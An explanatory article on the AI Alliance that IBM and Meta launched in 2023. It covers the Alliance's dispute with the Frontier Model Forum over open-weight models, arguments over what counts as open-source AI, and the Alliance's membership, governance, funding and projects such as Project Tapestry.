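# The AI Alliance and the split between open-model coalitions and frontier-lab safety groups

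## What divided AI companies over open models before the AI Alliance?

The AI Alliance is a coalition of technology companies, universities and start-ups that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 to promote the open development of artificial intelligence (AI). Five months earlier, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body for the safety of the most capable AI models. Members of both groups say they support responsible AI. O'Brien (2023), in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, described an open camp and a closed camp that disagreed about whether to make the technology underneath AI products widely accessible and about who should profit from it. Most of that disagreement is about what a developer does with a model's weights.

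### Weights and degrees of openness

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute its output, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. They can also alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Using published weights avoids the cost of training a model from scratch, which is hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts.

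Developers give outsiders different amounts of access. Google kept its Flamingo model to itself. Midjourney lets people use its image generator only through an application. Anthropic lets programmers send requests to Claude 4 from their own software, and OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 without handing over the weights. All of these are closed models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A few developers also publish their training data and code, sometimes with limits on use, as the BigScience project did with its BLOOM model. Developers don't always open up their models in that order. The OECD points out that a developer can publish the code that runs a model and keep the weights closed.

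Llama 2, which Meta released on 18 July 2023, is the standard example of open weights under a restrictive licence. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) lets users copy, modify and redistribute the model for free, but it bars them from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model and requires them to follow an acceptable use policy. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must also ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. This requirement does not apply to companies that reached that size later.

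Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, nevertheless announced Llama 2 as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the established definition of open-source software, asked Meta to correct him. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against any person or group, or against any field of work. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, OSI explained that the user limit broke the first rule and the acceptable use policy broke the second. It argued that nobody can know in advance which uses of a technology will turn out well, and that Meta's policy ruled out areas where the model might do a lot of good, such as critical infrastructure. OSI did not object to Meta protecting itself from competitors, only to its describing the model as open source.

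Critics call this kind of mislabelling "openwashing". Even OpenUK, a British industry body for open technology and Meta's partner in the launch, says in its *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) that Llama 2 was "open innovation" and never open source. The accusation appeared in the *New York Times* and the *Economist* in 2024. By then Meta had released newer versions of Llama under new terms. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, OSI found that those terms failed its definition too.

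The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a separate standard for AI, the Open Source AI Definition, in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer has to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot share, but must still describe where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered.

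SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) reported that Meta immediately rejected OSI's definition of open-source AI. Few others have adopted it. OpenUK counts 25 organisations and 170 individuals that have endorsed the definition, few of them developers, and five models that have passed OSI's validation. Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and the models of the French company Mistral do not meet it. In 2026 the G7 digital ministers still described the meaning of both "open weight" and "open source" AI as disputed, so a company that says it supports open-source AI may mean anything from a restricted download to full publication.

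For oversight, the important distinction is between closed models and all others. The developer of a closed model runs it on computers it controls, so it can watch how people use the model, correct a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. IAPS's *Deployment Corrections*, a plan for responding to incidents with advanced models, relies on these powers and warns that such restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for models like Llama 2. Hosting sites can delete their copies of released weights, which stops casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Meta's licence entitles it to order a user who breaks the terms to delete Llama 2, but Meta has no technical means of enforcing the order. This loss of control is also part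 of the appeal of open weights, since users can keep sensitive data on their own machines and outside researchers can test the model without the developer's consent.

### From one partnership to a separate forum

The companies had once worked in the same group. On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit for research and best practice in areas such as the fairness, transparency and reliability of AI systems. According to the founding press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), companies and non-companies would be equally represented on the board, and the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments. The photograph with *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) shows four of the founders side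 by side: Yann LeCun of Facebook, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. Seven years later Facebook, by then renamed Meta, and IBM led the AI Alliance, while Microsoft and Google had helped to found the FMF.

The leak of Meta's first Llama model in early 2023 gave AI companies a reason to disagree about open models. Meta had offered the model only to researchers, but it leaked within a week. Programmers outside the large companies then improved it so quickly that someone at Google warned in a memo, which also leaked, "we have no moat". According to OpenUK, closed developers had relied on the enormous cost of training to keep others out, and now their customers might refuse to pay for what they could get free.

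OpenAI's leaders were meanwhile arguing publicly for caution. In an April interview hosted by Stanford University, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that there were commercial reasons against open source. He added that, in the longer term, a system might be too powerful to publish safely, such as an AI that had learned to set up its own biological laboratory. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that he favoured a government agency to license AI development. A commentary at Econlib, an economics site, described this as an attempt to reduce the number of competitors by law. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, and the term recurred in the debate for the rest of the year.

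Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, eight days after Meta released Llama 2. The joint text, which Google published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, set out four aims:

- to advance research on AI safety, including independent and standardised evaluations of what models can do
- to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models
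- to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies
- to support applications of AI to problems such as climate change, cancer detection and cyber threats

For its first year, the founders planned a public library of tests for frontier models and secure channels for companies and governments to share information about risks. They also promised an advisory board.

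Membership was open to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to their safety and were willing to take part in joint work. The founders defined frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition covers no existing model, but in practice it limited membership to the few companies able to build the next generation. The announcement did not mention open or closed release, so a developer of open models could in principle have met every criterion. However, neither Meta nor IBM was among the founders.

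The Forum's founders praised the Partnership on AI and said they would look for ways to work with it. Companies had founded the Partnership too, but they had promised non-companies equal representation on its board and had said that it did not intend to lobby. The Forum's founders planned to consult civil society and governments, but in their announcement they reserved no board seats for either and did not promise to stay out of lobbying. On the day of the launch, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the Forum possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". That was a guess about what the Forum would do. In the announcement, the founders offered to support government initiatives and did not ask for any particular law.

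### The quarrel of autumn 2023

In September the investor Bill Gurley complained that the leading AI companies were using their meetings with government to spread a negative message about open source. He believed they were doing this because open source was their biggest threat, Fortune (2023) reported.

LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, took a milder line before the Senate intelligence committee on 19 September. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) argued that open release lets many more people test a model, find its weaknesses and fix them publicly. He said it would also give businesses and researchers tools they could not afford to build, and give a whole industry a shared base, as the internet had. He thought openness would help the United States keep its lead, because American developers would improve the models faster than adversaries could use them. Yet he told the senators that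 not every model "can or should be open sourced", and he welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults.

The two sides could still agree on a text as late as 24 October 2023, when the Partnership on AI (2023) released draft guidance on deploying AI models. The Partnership had consulted people from Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. The *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* (2023) recommended that developers release frontier models in stages and restrict access until they had demonstrated adequate safeguards. It had separate guidelines for open models. Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta and was a vice-chair of the Partnership's board, publicly praised the guidance, as did Horvitz of Microsoft and Rossi of IBM.

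Five days later, in an X post that DailyAI reproduced, LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. He said Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him, were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. He warned that if regulation killed off open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what everybody reads and sees. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he had elsewhere attributed the calls for regulation to a "superiority complex" among leading companies that trusted only themselves to build AI safely.

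Hassabis answered two days later in a CNBC interview. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* reports that he denied seeking regulatory capture and described the risks that he thought called for oversight. He said AI was already producing misinformation, deepfakes and bias. Bad actors could also turn general-purpose systems to harmful ends, which he called a question of "proliferation of these systems and access to these systems". Later, developers would have to keep systems as capable as people under control, and he wanted governments to start on that problem well before the danger was close. Of these risks, misuse bears most directly on open weights, because a developer that has published a model can no longer decide who uses it.

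The evidence supports part of LeCun's charge. Altman had publicly asked for licensing, and a licensing rule can favour companies that can afford to comply. The motive is harder to establish. Some people who worried about open models had no closed model to sell. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group and longtime critic of Meta, called it irresponsible to release such models while no guardrails existed. Meta was also spending money to influence the debate. OpenUK attributes much of Llama's success to Meta's marketing and policy funding, and mentions the many reports commissioned across technology policy organisations.

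On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with "widely available" weights but did not impose the ban LeCun feared. The order recognised both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, including the removal of a model's safeguards. It gave the Commerce Secretary until the following July to recommend what to do.

Although they traded insults, the two sides were often talking about different systems. LeCun defended sharing current technology openly, and he had told the senators that even the most powerful models were far from human intelligence. Sutskever's example of a biological laboratory concerned a future model. A person could consistently support publishing the weights of current models but withholding those of future ones, and LeCun's testimony left room for that position. The harder disagreement was over who should decide when a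 model was too dangerous to release, and what the law should regulate. LeCun listed "product regulations" among the forces he trusted to keep AI safe, so he accepted rules on what companies sell. He opposed rules on research and the release of models, which a licensing agency would impose.

Supporters of openness made a broader appeal around the time of the UK government's AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, hosted on the website of Firefox maker Mozilla, collected 1,821 signatures. Its signatories conceded that criminals can abuse open models and that unprepared developers can misuse them, but said the same was true of proprietary technology. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison" for AI safety, arguing that public access and scrutiny made technology safer and that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power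 in a few companies.

LeCun and Pineau signed for Meta, alongside Arthur Mensch of Mistral and the computer scientist Andrew Ng. Government ministers from France and Taiwan also signed, as did researchers known for their work on the harms of AI, such as Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji. None of the first 82 people listed gave IBM or any of the FMF's four founders as an affiliation. Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative signed too, although OSI and Meta still disagreed over whether Llama was open source. He and LeCun could sign the same text because the signatories acknowledged that they held different views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI. They asked for investment in "a spectrum of approaches", without saying which models developers should publish or under what licence.

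## Who founded the AI Alliance in December 2023, and what did it promise?

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023, about five weeks after the statement on openness that Mozilla hosted. Unlike that statement, which only asked people to sign, the Alliance asked organisations to work together on projects ranging from safety tests to chip software. It said in its launch announcement that its purpose was to support "open innovation and open science in AI". The founders expected collaboration to speed up innovation and help them find and reduce specific risks before a product reached the public.

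### The six objectives

The founders planned to start new projects, or expand existing ones, with six objectives:

- to build benchmarks, evaluation standards and other tools for responsible AI, including a catalogue of vetted tools for safety, security and trust
- to develop more open foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks, including models for science and for many languages
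- to improve the software that developers need to use AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, and to get more people to use it
- to support AI training and exploratory research, with academics and students contributing to models and tools
- to produce educational material for the public and policymakers on the benefits, risks and regulation of AI
- to start initiatives and hold events that encourage safe open development and show how members use open technology

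Only the benchmarks and the catalogue of vetted tools were mainly safety work. The models, chip software and training were meant to build technology and teach people to build it. The educational material was meant to persuade policymakers, and the events were partly meant to publicize open development.

From the start, the founders wanted to inform policymakers about "precision regulation", IBM's term for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. *Champion for Openness*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put this more bluntly as a plan to "educate and lobby policymakers". Gizmodo's *What Does Open Source AI Actually Mean* later called the Alliance a "lobbying coalition". That description covers only part of the programme, but the Alliance no longer presents its policy work only as education. Its website now lists advocacy, which includes promoting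 "open AI policy", alongside building and educating.

To improve safety, the founders promised to provide tools. A developer could take a test from the catalogue, run it on a model and fix the faults it found. However, the founders did not require members to run any tests or to withhold a model that failed them. They also set no conditions for membership, whereas the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) admitted only frontier-model developers that had shown a strong commitment to safety. The FMF's founders had not promised in their own announcement to withhold unsafe models either.

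Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said that members would share tools and knowledge to help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". This is a reasonable claim for much of the safety work, since OpenAI or Google could run a benchmark (a set of questions or tasks with a scoring method) on a closed model without releasing the weights. Clegg's wording was also compatible with Yann LeCun's Senate testimony that not every model should be open, and joining the Alliance did not commit Meta to publishing its next model.

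Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, doubted that the Alliance would add much. In SiliconANGLE's *IBM, Meta and others team up with academia and advocacy groups* (2023), he said developers could already measure performance with MLPerf and check fairness with AI Fairness 360, among other tools. He thought the launch was "more of an attention-seeking headline than anything concrete". Alliance members had made both tools. MLPerf comes from MLCommons, a founding member, and AI Fairness 360 from IBM. The Alliance therefore had expertise in testing, but it could add to its members' existing work only by improving these tools or getting more developers to use them.

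### The founding members

The founders listed 57 members and collaborators, including IBM and Meta, and described the total as "over 50." DeepLearning.AI also counted 57. Other reports gave lower figures, such as "more than 40" in 9to5Mac, which cited Bloomberg. Both "over 50" and "more than 40" are consistent with 57.

The table below sorts the 57 by their main activity. Some would fit in two categories. IBM, for example, is under software and cloud because it mostly sells software and services, but it also develops the Granite models.

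| Type of member | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their institutes | 20 | Yale, ETH Zurich, University of Tokyo, IIT Bombay |
| Software and cloud firms | 15 | IBM, Red Hat, Oracle, ServiceNow, Hugging Face |
| Non-profits | 7 | Linux Foundation, MLCommons, Partnership on AI, Cleveland Clinic |
| Chip and hardware makers | 5 | AMD, Intel, Cerebras, Dell, Sony |
| Model developers | 5 | Meta, Stability AI, Sakana AI, Silo AI, SB Intuitions |
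| Public agencies and intergovernmental bodies | 5 | NASA, National Science Foundation, CERN, A*STAR, ICTP |

Companies made up 25 of the 57 members. Only five members mainly built models, and Meta was by far the largest. Most of the others taught AI, did research with it, supplied equipment or software for it, or built products on other people's models. By contrast, all four founders of the FMF were technology companies with a direct stake in the most advanced models. The Alliance's members came from many countries, including Japan, India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, although BigDATAwire's *The IBM-Meta AI Alliance Promotes Safe and Open AI Progress* (2023) noted that no major Chinese cloud company was on the list.

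The non-profits were mostly technical or scientific. The Linux Foundation and NumFOCUS support open-source software, MLCommons develops benchmarks, and the Simons Foundation funds science. The Partnership on AI was the only one that worked mainly on AI's effects on society. Groups that campaigned against the release of powerful models, such as the Center for Humane Technology, were not among the founders.

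The 57 participants were also not all separate or equally committed. IBM owns Red Hat, and Travis Oliphant was chief executive of two of the software firms, Quansight and OpenTeams. The founders did not distinguish members from collaborators in their list. The director of the National Science Foundation said his agency would "partner with" the Alliance through a pilot programme that gives American researchers access to AI resources. NASA's chief science data officer wrote only that the agency was excited about "efforts like the AI Alliance".

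These agencies gave the Alliance prestige, but it was not clear that their governments had endorsed it. PYMNTS reported in *IBM, Meta Launch 50+ Member Alliance Promoting Open-Source AI Development* that the agencies had not immediately replied to its request for comment. The same article put the members' combined research and development spending at more than $80 billion a year, but that covered all their own research and was not a budget for the Alliance. PYMNTS also warned that so many organisations with competing interests might struggle to present a united front.

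### Who was absent

Most of the companies that led the AI market had not joined the Alliance, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. PYMNTS reported that the Alliance and the FMF had no members in common. Elon Musk's company xAI belonged to neither group, although Musk had said he was biased towards open source. Two leading university centres, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had not joined the Alliance either.

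The lack of shared members is weaker evidence of a clean division than it seems, because the two groups had very different entry rules. Few of the Alliance's universities, agencies and software firms could have joined the FMF, because they did not develop frontier models. The absence of companies that could have belonged to both is more informative, above all Meta's from the FMF and Google's and Microsoft's from the Alliance. Even these absences do not prove hostility, since a company may not have been invited or may have seen little benefit in joining.

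Some developers of open models had not joined either, including the French company Mistral and the developers of GPT-Neo. Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch had, however, signed the Mozilla statement a few weeks earlier. *Champion for Openness* pointed out that Mistral and the GPT-Neo developers had both released models under more permissive licences than Meta's. Membership of the Alliance therefore did not reliably indicate how openly a developer published its work.

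The two sides also had links that don't show up when their member lists are compared. Microsoft already offered Meta's Llama 2 to its Azure cloud customers. The Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft and Amazon had helped to found in 2016, had joined the Alliance. Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, said it would keep working with its own partners as well as with Alliance members.

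Nvidia's absence was different, because in 2023 it was known mainly for chips, not closed models. Its competitors AMD, Intel and Cerebras were members, and the Alliance's plan to improve software for a wider range of accelerators would help them win customers from Nvidia.

Analysts disagreed about how much the absences mattered. Thurai told SiliconANGLE that the Alliance would have an effect only if more of the industry's major companies joined, and that he would like to see the top ten take part. Dave Vellante of theCUBE Research was not surprised that the market leaders had stayed away, but he thought Amazon would have been a natural leader for such a group because its cloud service offered customers a wide choice of models. His colleague Rob Strechay thought the absent companies might regret not taking part if governments came to treat the Alliance as an important organisation to consult.

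### A challenge to the leading labs?

Much of the press described the launch as an attack on the companies that had stayed out. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, described the alliance as an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. South China Morning Post's *Meta, IBM and Intel join alliance for open AI development* predicted a clash with OpenAI and Google over the future of the technology. Fierce Network's *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance poised to square up* described it similarly.

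In their own text, which was much milder, the founders argued only that more collaboration would help. They did not name a rival lab, ask for a law against closed models or, as SiliconANGLE noticed, criticise the secrecy of companies such as OpenAI. A few members' statements at the end of the announcement were sharper. Rohan Malhotra, chief executive of the insurance technology company Roadzen, contrasted the Alliance with "AI being tightly controlled by a few entities". CJ Desai, president of ServiceNow, said there was no room for "a winner-take-all approach".

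IBM's executives were more combative when they spoke to journalists. Darío Gil, IBM's head of research, complained to Weiss that the past year's discussion of AI had focused on "a very small number of institutions". When Weiss asked which ones, Gil replied, "You know who." In an interview with O'Brien, he compared closed AI to something locked in a barrel. Chris Padilla, who led IBM's government affairs, accused Microsoft of raising fears about open source to protect its business. He called this regulatory capture and said Microsoft had long opposed open-source programs that could compete with Windows or Office.

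So journalists had good reason to see a challenge, though most of it came from the interviews. Padilla's accusation fits Microsoft's history better than its conduct in 2023, when the company sold access to Meta's open-weight model as well as OpenAI's closed ones. The IBM executives also had an interest in presenting the field as larger than a few famous labs, since IBM was not one of them.

The Alliance has since adopted some of this tone. After a webinar on 29 July 2026, it compared "closed, metered access" to AI with the walled-garden internet services of the early 1990s and said it was "racing to keep AI on the open path".

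### What did the Alliance mean by "open"?

The main criticism of the launch was that the founders had promised open AI without defining "open". Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice-president for AI research, acknowledged this in an interview for *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023), saying that the Alliance did not yet have a point of view and wanted a working group to form one. He suggested several levels of openness, and standards for deciding which level a model had reached and what developers should always have to publish.

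The omission mattered because the members' models varied so much in openness. *Champion for Openness* distinguished between semi-open models such as Llama 2, models under standard open-source licences, and releases that also included the training code. Though critical, the article was sympathetic to the Alliance, calling it a promising way to promote openness, and DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, had signed the Mozilla statement.

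Lazzaro was more suspicious of Meta's role. She recalled that researchers had called Meta's claim that Llama 2 was open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". To her, Meta appeared to be changing the ideals of open source instead of accepting them. She thought the presence of CERN, the Linux Foundation and more than a dozen academic institutions provided some balance.

The Alliance replied in a later statement, which it published in or after March 2025. By then the Open Source Initiative (OSI) had released its Open Source AI Definition. The AI Alliance proposed a "working definition" of its own, under which a person with a technical background should reasonably be able to use, modify, study and share an open-source model. To make this possible, a developer would typically release:

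- the trained weights
- the source code of the model's architecture, which users need to run it
- a permissive licence
- technical documentation, often called a model card

OSI's definition protects the same four freedoms but also requires the training code and information about the training data. The Alliance encourages developers to publish these and calls doing so "open science", but does not require them for a model to count as open source. The difference matters most for the freedom to study a model. Someone with only the weights can test the model's behaviour and fine-tune it, but cannot check what data the developer used or build a comparable model using the same method.

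The Alliance named Llama among its examples, alongside IBM's Granite, DeepSeek's R1 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Llama fits even the Alliance's own definition poorly, because Meta's licence is only loosely permissive, restricting both who may use the model and what they may do with it. In May 2026, digital ministers from the G7 (2026) proposed a more precise vocabulary with four categories of openness. They reserved "Open Weights AI" for models under an open-source licence without restrictions, and put models with commercial or other limits on use in a lower category, "Weights Available AI". The Alliance's working definition describes Open Weights AI, while Llama falls under Weights Available AI.

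The Alliance defended its looser standard on practical grounds, arguing that open-source software had taken years to get a settled definition and that AI needed time too. It said a "monolithic" definition might make developers less willing to share their best models, and a law with too narrow a definition might leave advanced AI in the hands of a few large companies. As evidence that the existing approach worked, it cited more than a billion downloads of Llama and a survey finding that 14 million developers used open-source AI models. These figures show that many people find the weights useful, but not whether a model with a restrictive licence is open source or whether a stricter definition would have stopped Meta from releasing Llama.

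The Open Source Initiative (OSI) rejects the idea that a model can be open source to a degree. In its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), OSI representative Stefano Maffulli described open source as a "binary gate threshold", meaning that software licences differ but must all meet the same minimum. OSI staff also objected to calling models "open source AI" when only their weights are open.

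This dispute has legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act contains exemptions for open-source AI. A company that publishes its weights but not its training code could lose an exemption under a strict definition, and might then decide not to publish. The Alliance's worry about incentives is reasonable in that case, but it is less convincing as an argument about names, since a company can publish the same files and call them open weights. The G7 ministers asked anyone who describes an AI model as open to state which components are available and with what restrictions. Their four categories are closer to the framework of levels that Raghavan suggested in 2023 than to the single baseline that the Alliance later adopted.

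## How is the AI Alliance run and paid for, and what has it built?

The founders planned to run the Alliance through working groups. Sriram Raghavan of IBM wanted one to settle what "open" meant, and EP&T's *International community forms AI Alliance* (2023) reported that members would form groups on all the main topics. The Alliance would also set up a governing board and a technical oversight committee to write common standards for its projects.

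### One alliance, two organisations

On 20 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profit organisations to support more projects and raise significant funds. One is a research and education body under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and the other is a trade association under section 501(c)(6). A steering committee with representatives from 20 members continued to oversee the projects.

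Section 501(c)(3) covers charities, including scientific and educational bodies. Gifts to them are usually tax-deductible. In return, the organisation may not support candidates for office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. Many charities choose a formula based on their budget, which caps their lobbying spending at $1 million a year or less. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, so a charity can still publish research on AI policy or comment on an agency's draft rules.

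A 501(c)(6) association has no such cap on lobbying, provided it serves the common business interests of its members. Companies can generally deduct their dues as a business expense, but the AI Alliance warns prospective members that they can't deduct the part that pays for lobbying. With both bodies, the Alliance can seek tax-deductible gifts for research and also lobby more than a charity could.

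In its May 2026 privacy policy, the AI Alliance (2026) called the charity AI Alliance Community (the Community) and the trade association AI Alliance Innovation Association (the Association). Elsewhere it has called the trade association the AI Alliance Association or the Open Source AI Association.

The two bodies have separate boards but share staff, including the people in charge of finance and marketing. At a webinar in July 2026, the AI Alliance said the Association could raise funds for open-source projects and pay for non-profit AI initiatives. US law restricts payments from the charity to the Association, because the charity could otherwise avoid its lobbying limit by funding the Association's campaigns.

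The Community's tax status is not final. The Alliance called it a registered 501(c)(3) in June 2025, but at the end of November 2026 a footer notice on the Alliance's *Blogs* page still described its application to the tax authorities as pending. A charity may operate while it waits, and the authorities can backdate their approval. Until they approve the application, donors can't be certain their gifts are deductible.

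### Members and dues

The Alliance grew from 57 members and collaborators at its launch to more than 180 organisations by June 2025. In April 2026 it reported more than 200 in 29 countries (AI Alliance, 2026), and Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, an invitation to the July webinar, put the number at 205. Growth has slowed sharply, from more than 120 organisations added in the first year and a half to about 25 at most in the following 13 months.

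These totals do not show how many organisations pay. Companies that join the Association pay dues and automatically become members of the Community as well. The Association offers four levels of membership:

- Platinum members are its main sponsors and get a seat on the policy steering committee.
- Gold members can vote for the policy committee and have their logos at every event.
- Silver members are companies with more than 100 people, and get only the basic benefits.
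- Start-ups, small businesses and non-profits aligned with industry also get the basic benefits.

The basic benefits are access to working groups and events, publicity, and help with publishing. The Association advertised these levels without prices. Its largest contributors have the most say over policy. Universities are the largest group among the founders but have no level of their own.

The Association planned to spend dues on four kinds of policy work in 2026 and 2027. It wanted to run a media campaign with experts and public sign-on letters, publish explanatory articles, and teach Congress, the administration and federal agencies about open AI. It also wanted to write a modern equivalent of the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the Clinton administration's 1997 policy paper, which argued that private companies should lead the development of the internet and that governments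 should avoid undue restrictions. On its recruitment page, the Association warns that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and that regulation could block open-source models, a much more combative tone than that of the Alliance's launch announcement.

Membership commits an organisation to much less than this language might suggest, because the AI Alliance's requirements apply to its projects, not to everything a member sells. According to the Alliance, projects must meet minimum requirements on transparency, permissive licensing, intellectual property, opportunities for contributors and conduct. The Alliance also publishes a code of conduct and guidelines on competition law, a sensible precaution for a group that includes direct competitors such as AMD and Intel.

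### Changes on the boards

IBM and Meta were originally going to co-chair both boards. Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, became one co-chair of each board, and the Alliance reserved the other position for an unnamed Meta representative. The table shows the directors the Alliance announced in June 2025 and those it listed on four dates in 2026.

| Date | Community, 501(c)(3) | Association, 501(c)(6) |
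|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2025 | Annunziata (IBM), Jose Plehn (BrightQuery), Greg Lindahl (Common Crawl), Rebecca Weiss (MLCommons), unnamed representatives of Meta and ETH Zurich | Annunziata, Christopher Nguyen (Aitomatic), Sean Hughes (ServiceNow), an unnamed representative of Meta |
| 2 April 2026 | The same, with Meta and ETH Zurich "to be announced" | The same, with Meta "to be announced" |
| 13 June 2026 | Annunziata, Plehn, Lindahl, Weiss, Nguyen | Annunziata, Nguyen, Plehn |
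| 15 August 2026 | The same five, plus Yann LeCun (AMI Labs) | Annunziata |
| 29 November 2026 | LeCun, Plehn, Lindahl, Weiss, Nguyen | No names |

In April 2026, more than nine months after the announcement, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still named no one for either of Meta's seats. By June the page no longer listed Hughes or any seats for Meta or ETH Zurich. In August it named Annunziata as chairman of the Community and as the Association's only director, but by late November it listed him on neither board.

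The Alliance gave no reason for these changes on any of the pages. The lists alone don't show who resigned, who lost a seat or who never took one, or whether either company left the Alliance. In July 2026 the Association still listed Meta as a member. IBM hosted an Alliance event at its New York office in October, and in late November Agata Ferretti of IBM Research still led the Alliance's work in Europe. LeCun joined the board after leaving Meta, so he did not fill Meta's seat. He had co-founded AMI Labs, a start-up working on "world models", AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will behave.

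The Alliance had planned for its two main founders, IBM and Meta, to chair both boards. By late November 2026 neither company had an employee among the listed directors, which is a large and unexplained change from the plan. The Association was also inviting companies to pay for influence over its policy work while its public list of directors was blank.

### Models, data and software

The Alliance had more than 30 open projects by July 2026. Members keep control of "supported" projects, and the Alliance provides specific help. The Alliance runs "core" projects, which it earlier called "managed", and hosts their code. It offers help with computing, fundraising, licensing and security. Some projects produce safety and evaluation tools, while most of the others provide models, data or software for building AI products.

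Many of the models are for specialists. SemiKong is an open language model tuned for the semiconductor industry, and Aitomatic is one of its main developers. Other groups work on models for shipping, new materials, molecular discovery and geospatial data such as satellite images. These models do not compete with the leading labs' best models, but they are useful because general-purpose models may lack technical knowledge that companies in these fields need.

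The software includes Docling, which converts PDFs and other documents into a form that AI systems can use. A related Alliance project uses Docling to turn scientific papers into training data. The Alliance's Open Trusted Data Initiative is also compiling a catalogue of datasets with clear licences and records of their origin. A company that uses such data has a better chance of complying with laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires some developers to describe their training data.

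It is hard to tell how much of this work exists because of the Alliance. For example, the Alliance names IBM Research as the principal developer of Docling. IBM could have published Docling without a coalition, although the Alliance may have brought it more users and contributors. Project Tapestry is a better test of what the members can do together, because its design requires several organisations to train the same model.

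### Project Tapestry

The Alliance launched Project Tapestry on 8 April 2026 to train advanced open models across many organisations and countries. On the same day it appointed LeCun as chief science adviser, to guide the research. Nguyen, the head of Aitomatic and a director of the Alliance, is the project's chief architect. The immediate aim is to build software for joint training, and the long-term aim is to produce a shared model that performs better than any other in the world.

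LeCun's case for the project goes further than his earlier defence of open weights. He wrote of existing open models for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." The G20 Interfaith Forum's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* reports that he told the United Nations in June that most countries could neither afford nor justify building their own large language models. He also renewed his 2023 warning about dependence on a few American and Chinese companies. Supporters call the alternative "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country or institution controls and can adapt to its own laws, languages and values.

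#### How the joint training is meant to work

About 30 researchers and technical leaders worked on the design in Paris on 7 and 8 May. They included people from AMD, Nvidia, Red Hat, the French institute INRIA and the developers of the Chinese GLM models. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, the training is a cycle of four steps:

1. The consortium gives each participant a copy of a shared base model.
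2. The participant continues to train its copy on its own data, using computers it controls.
3. It sends back the changes to the weights, but not the data that produced them.
4. The consortium reviews the changes, combines those it accepts, and sends everyone the updated model.

The simplest way to combine the changes is to average them. If training at one site raised a weight by 0.2 and training at another lowered it by 0.1, the shared weight would rise by 0.05. Dean Wampler, who leads the Alliance's technology work, told the workshop that Tapestry would need more than averaging. He wanted a record of every version, reviewers like those who approve changes to open-source software, and a way to undo a single participant's contribution.

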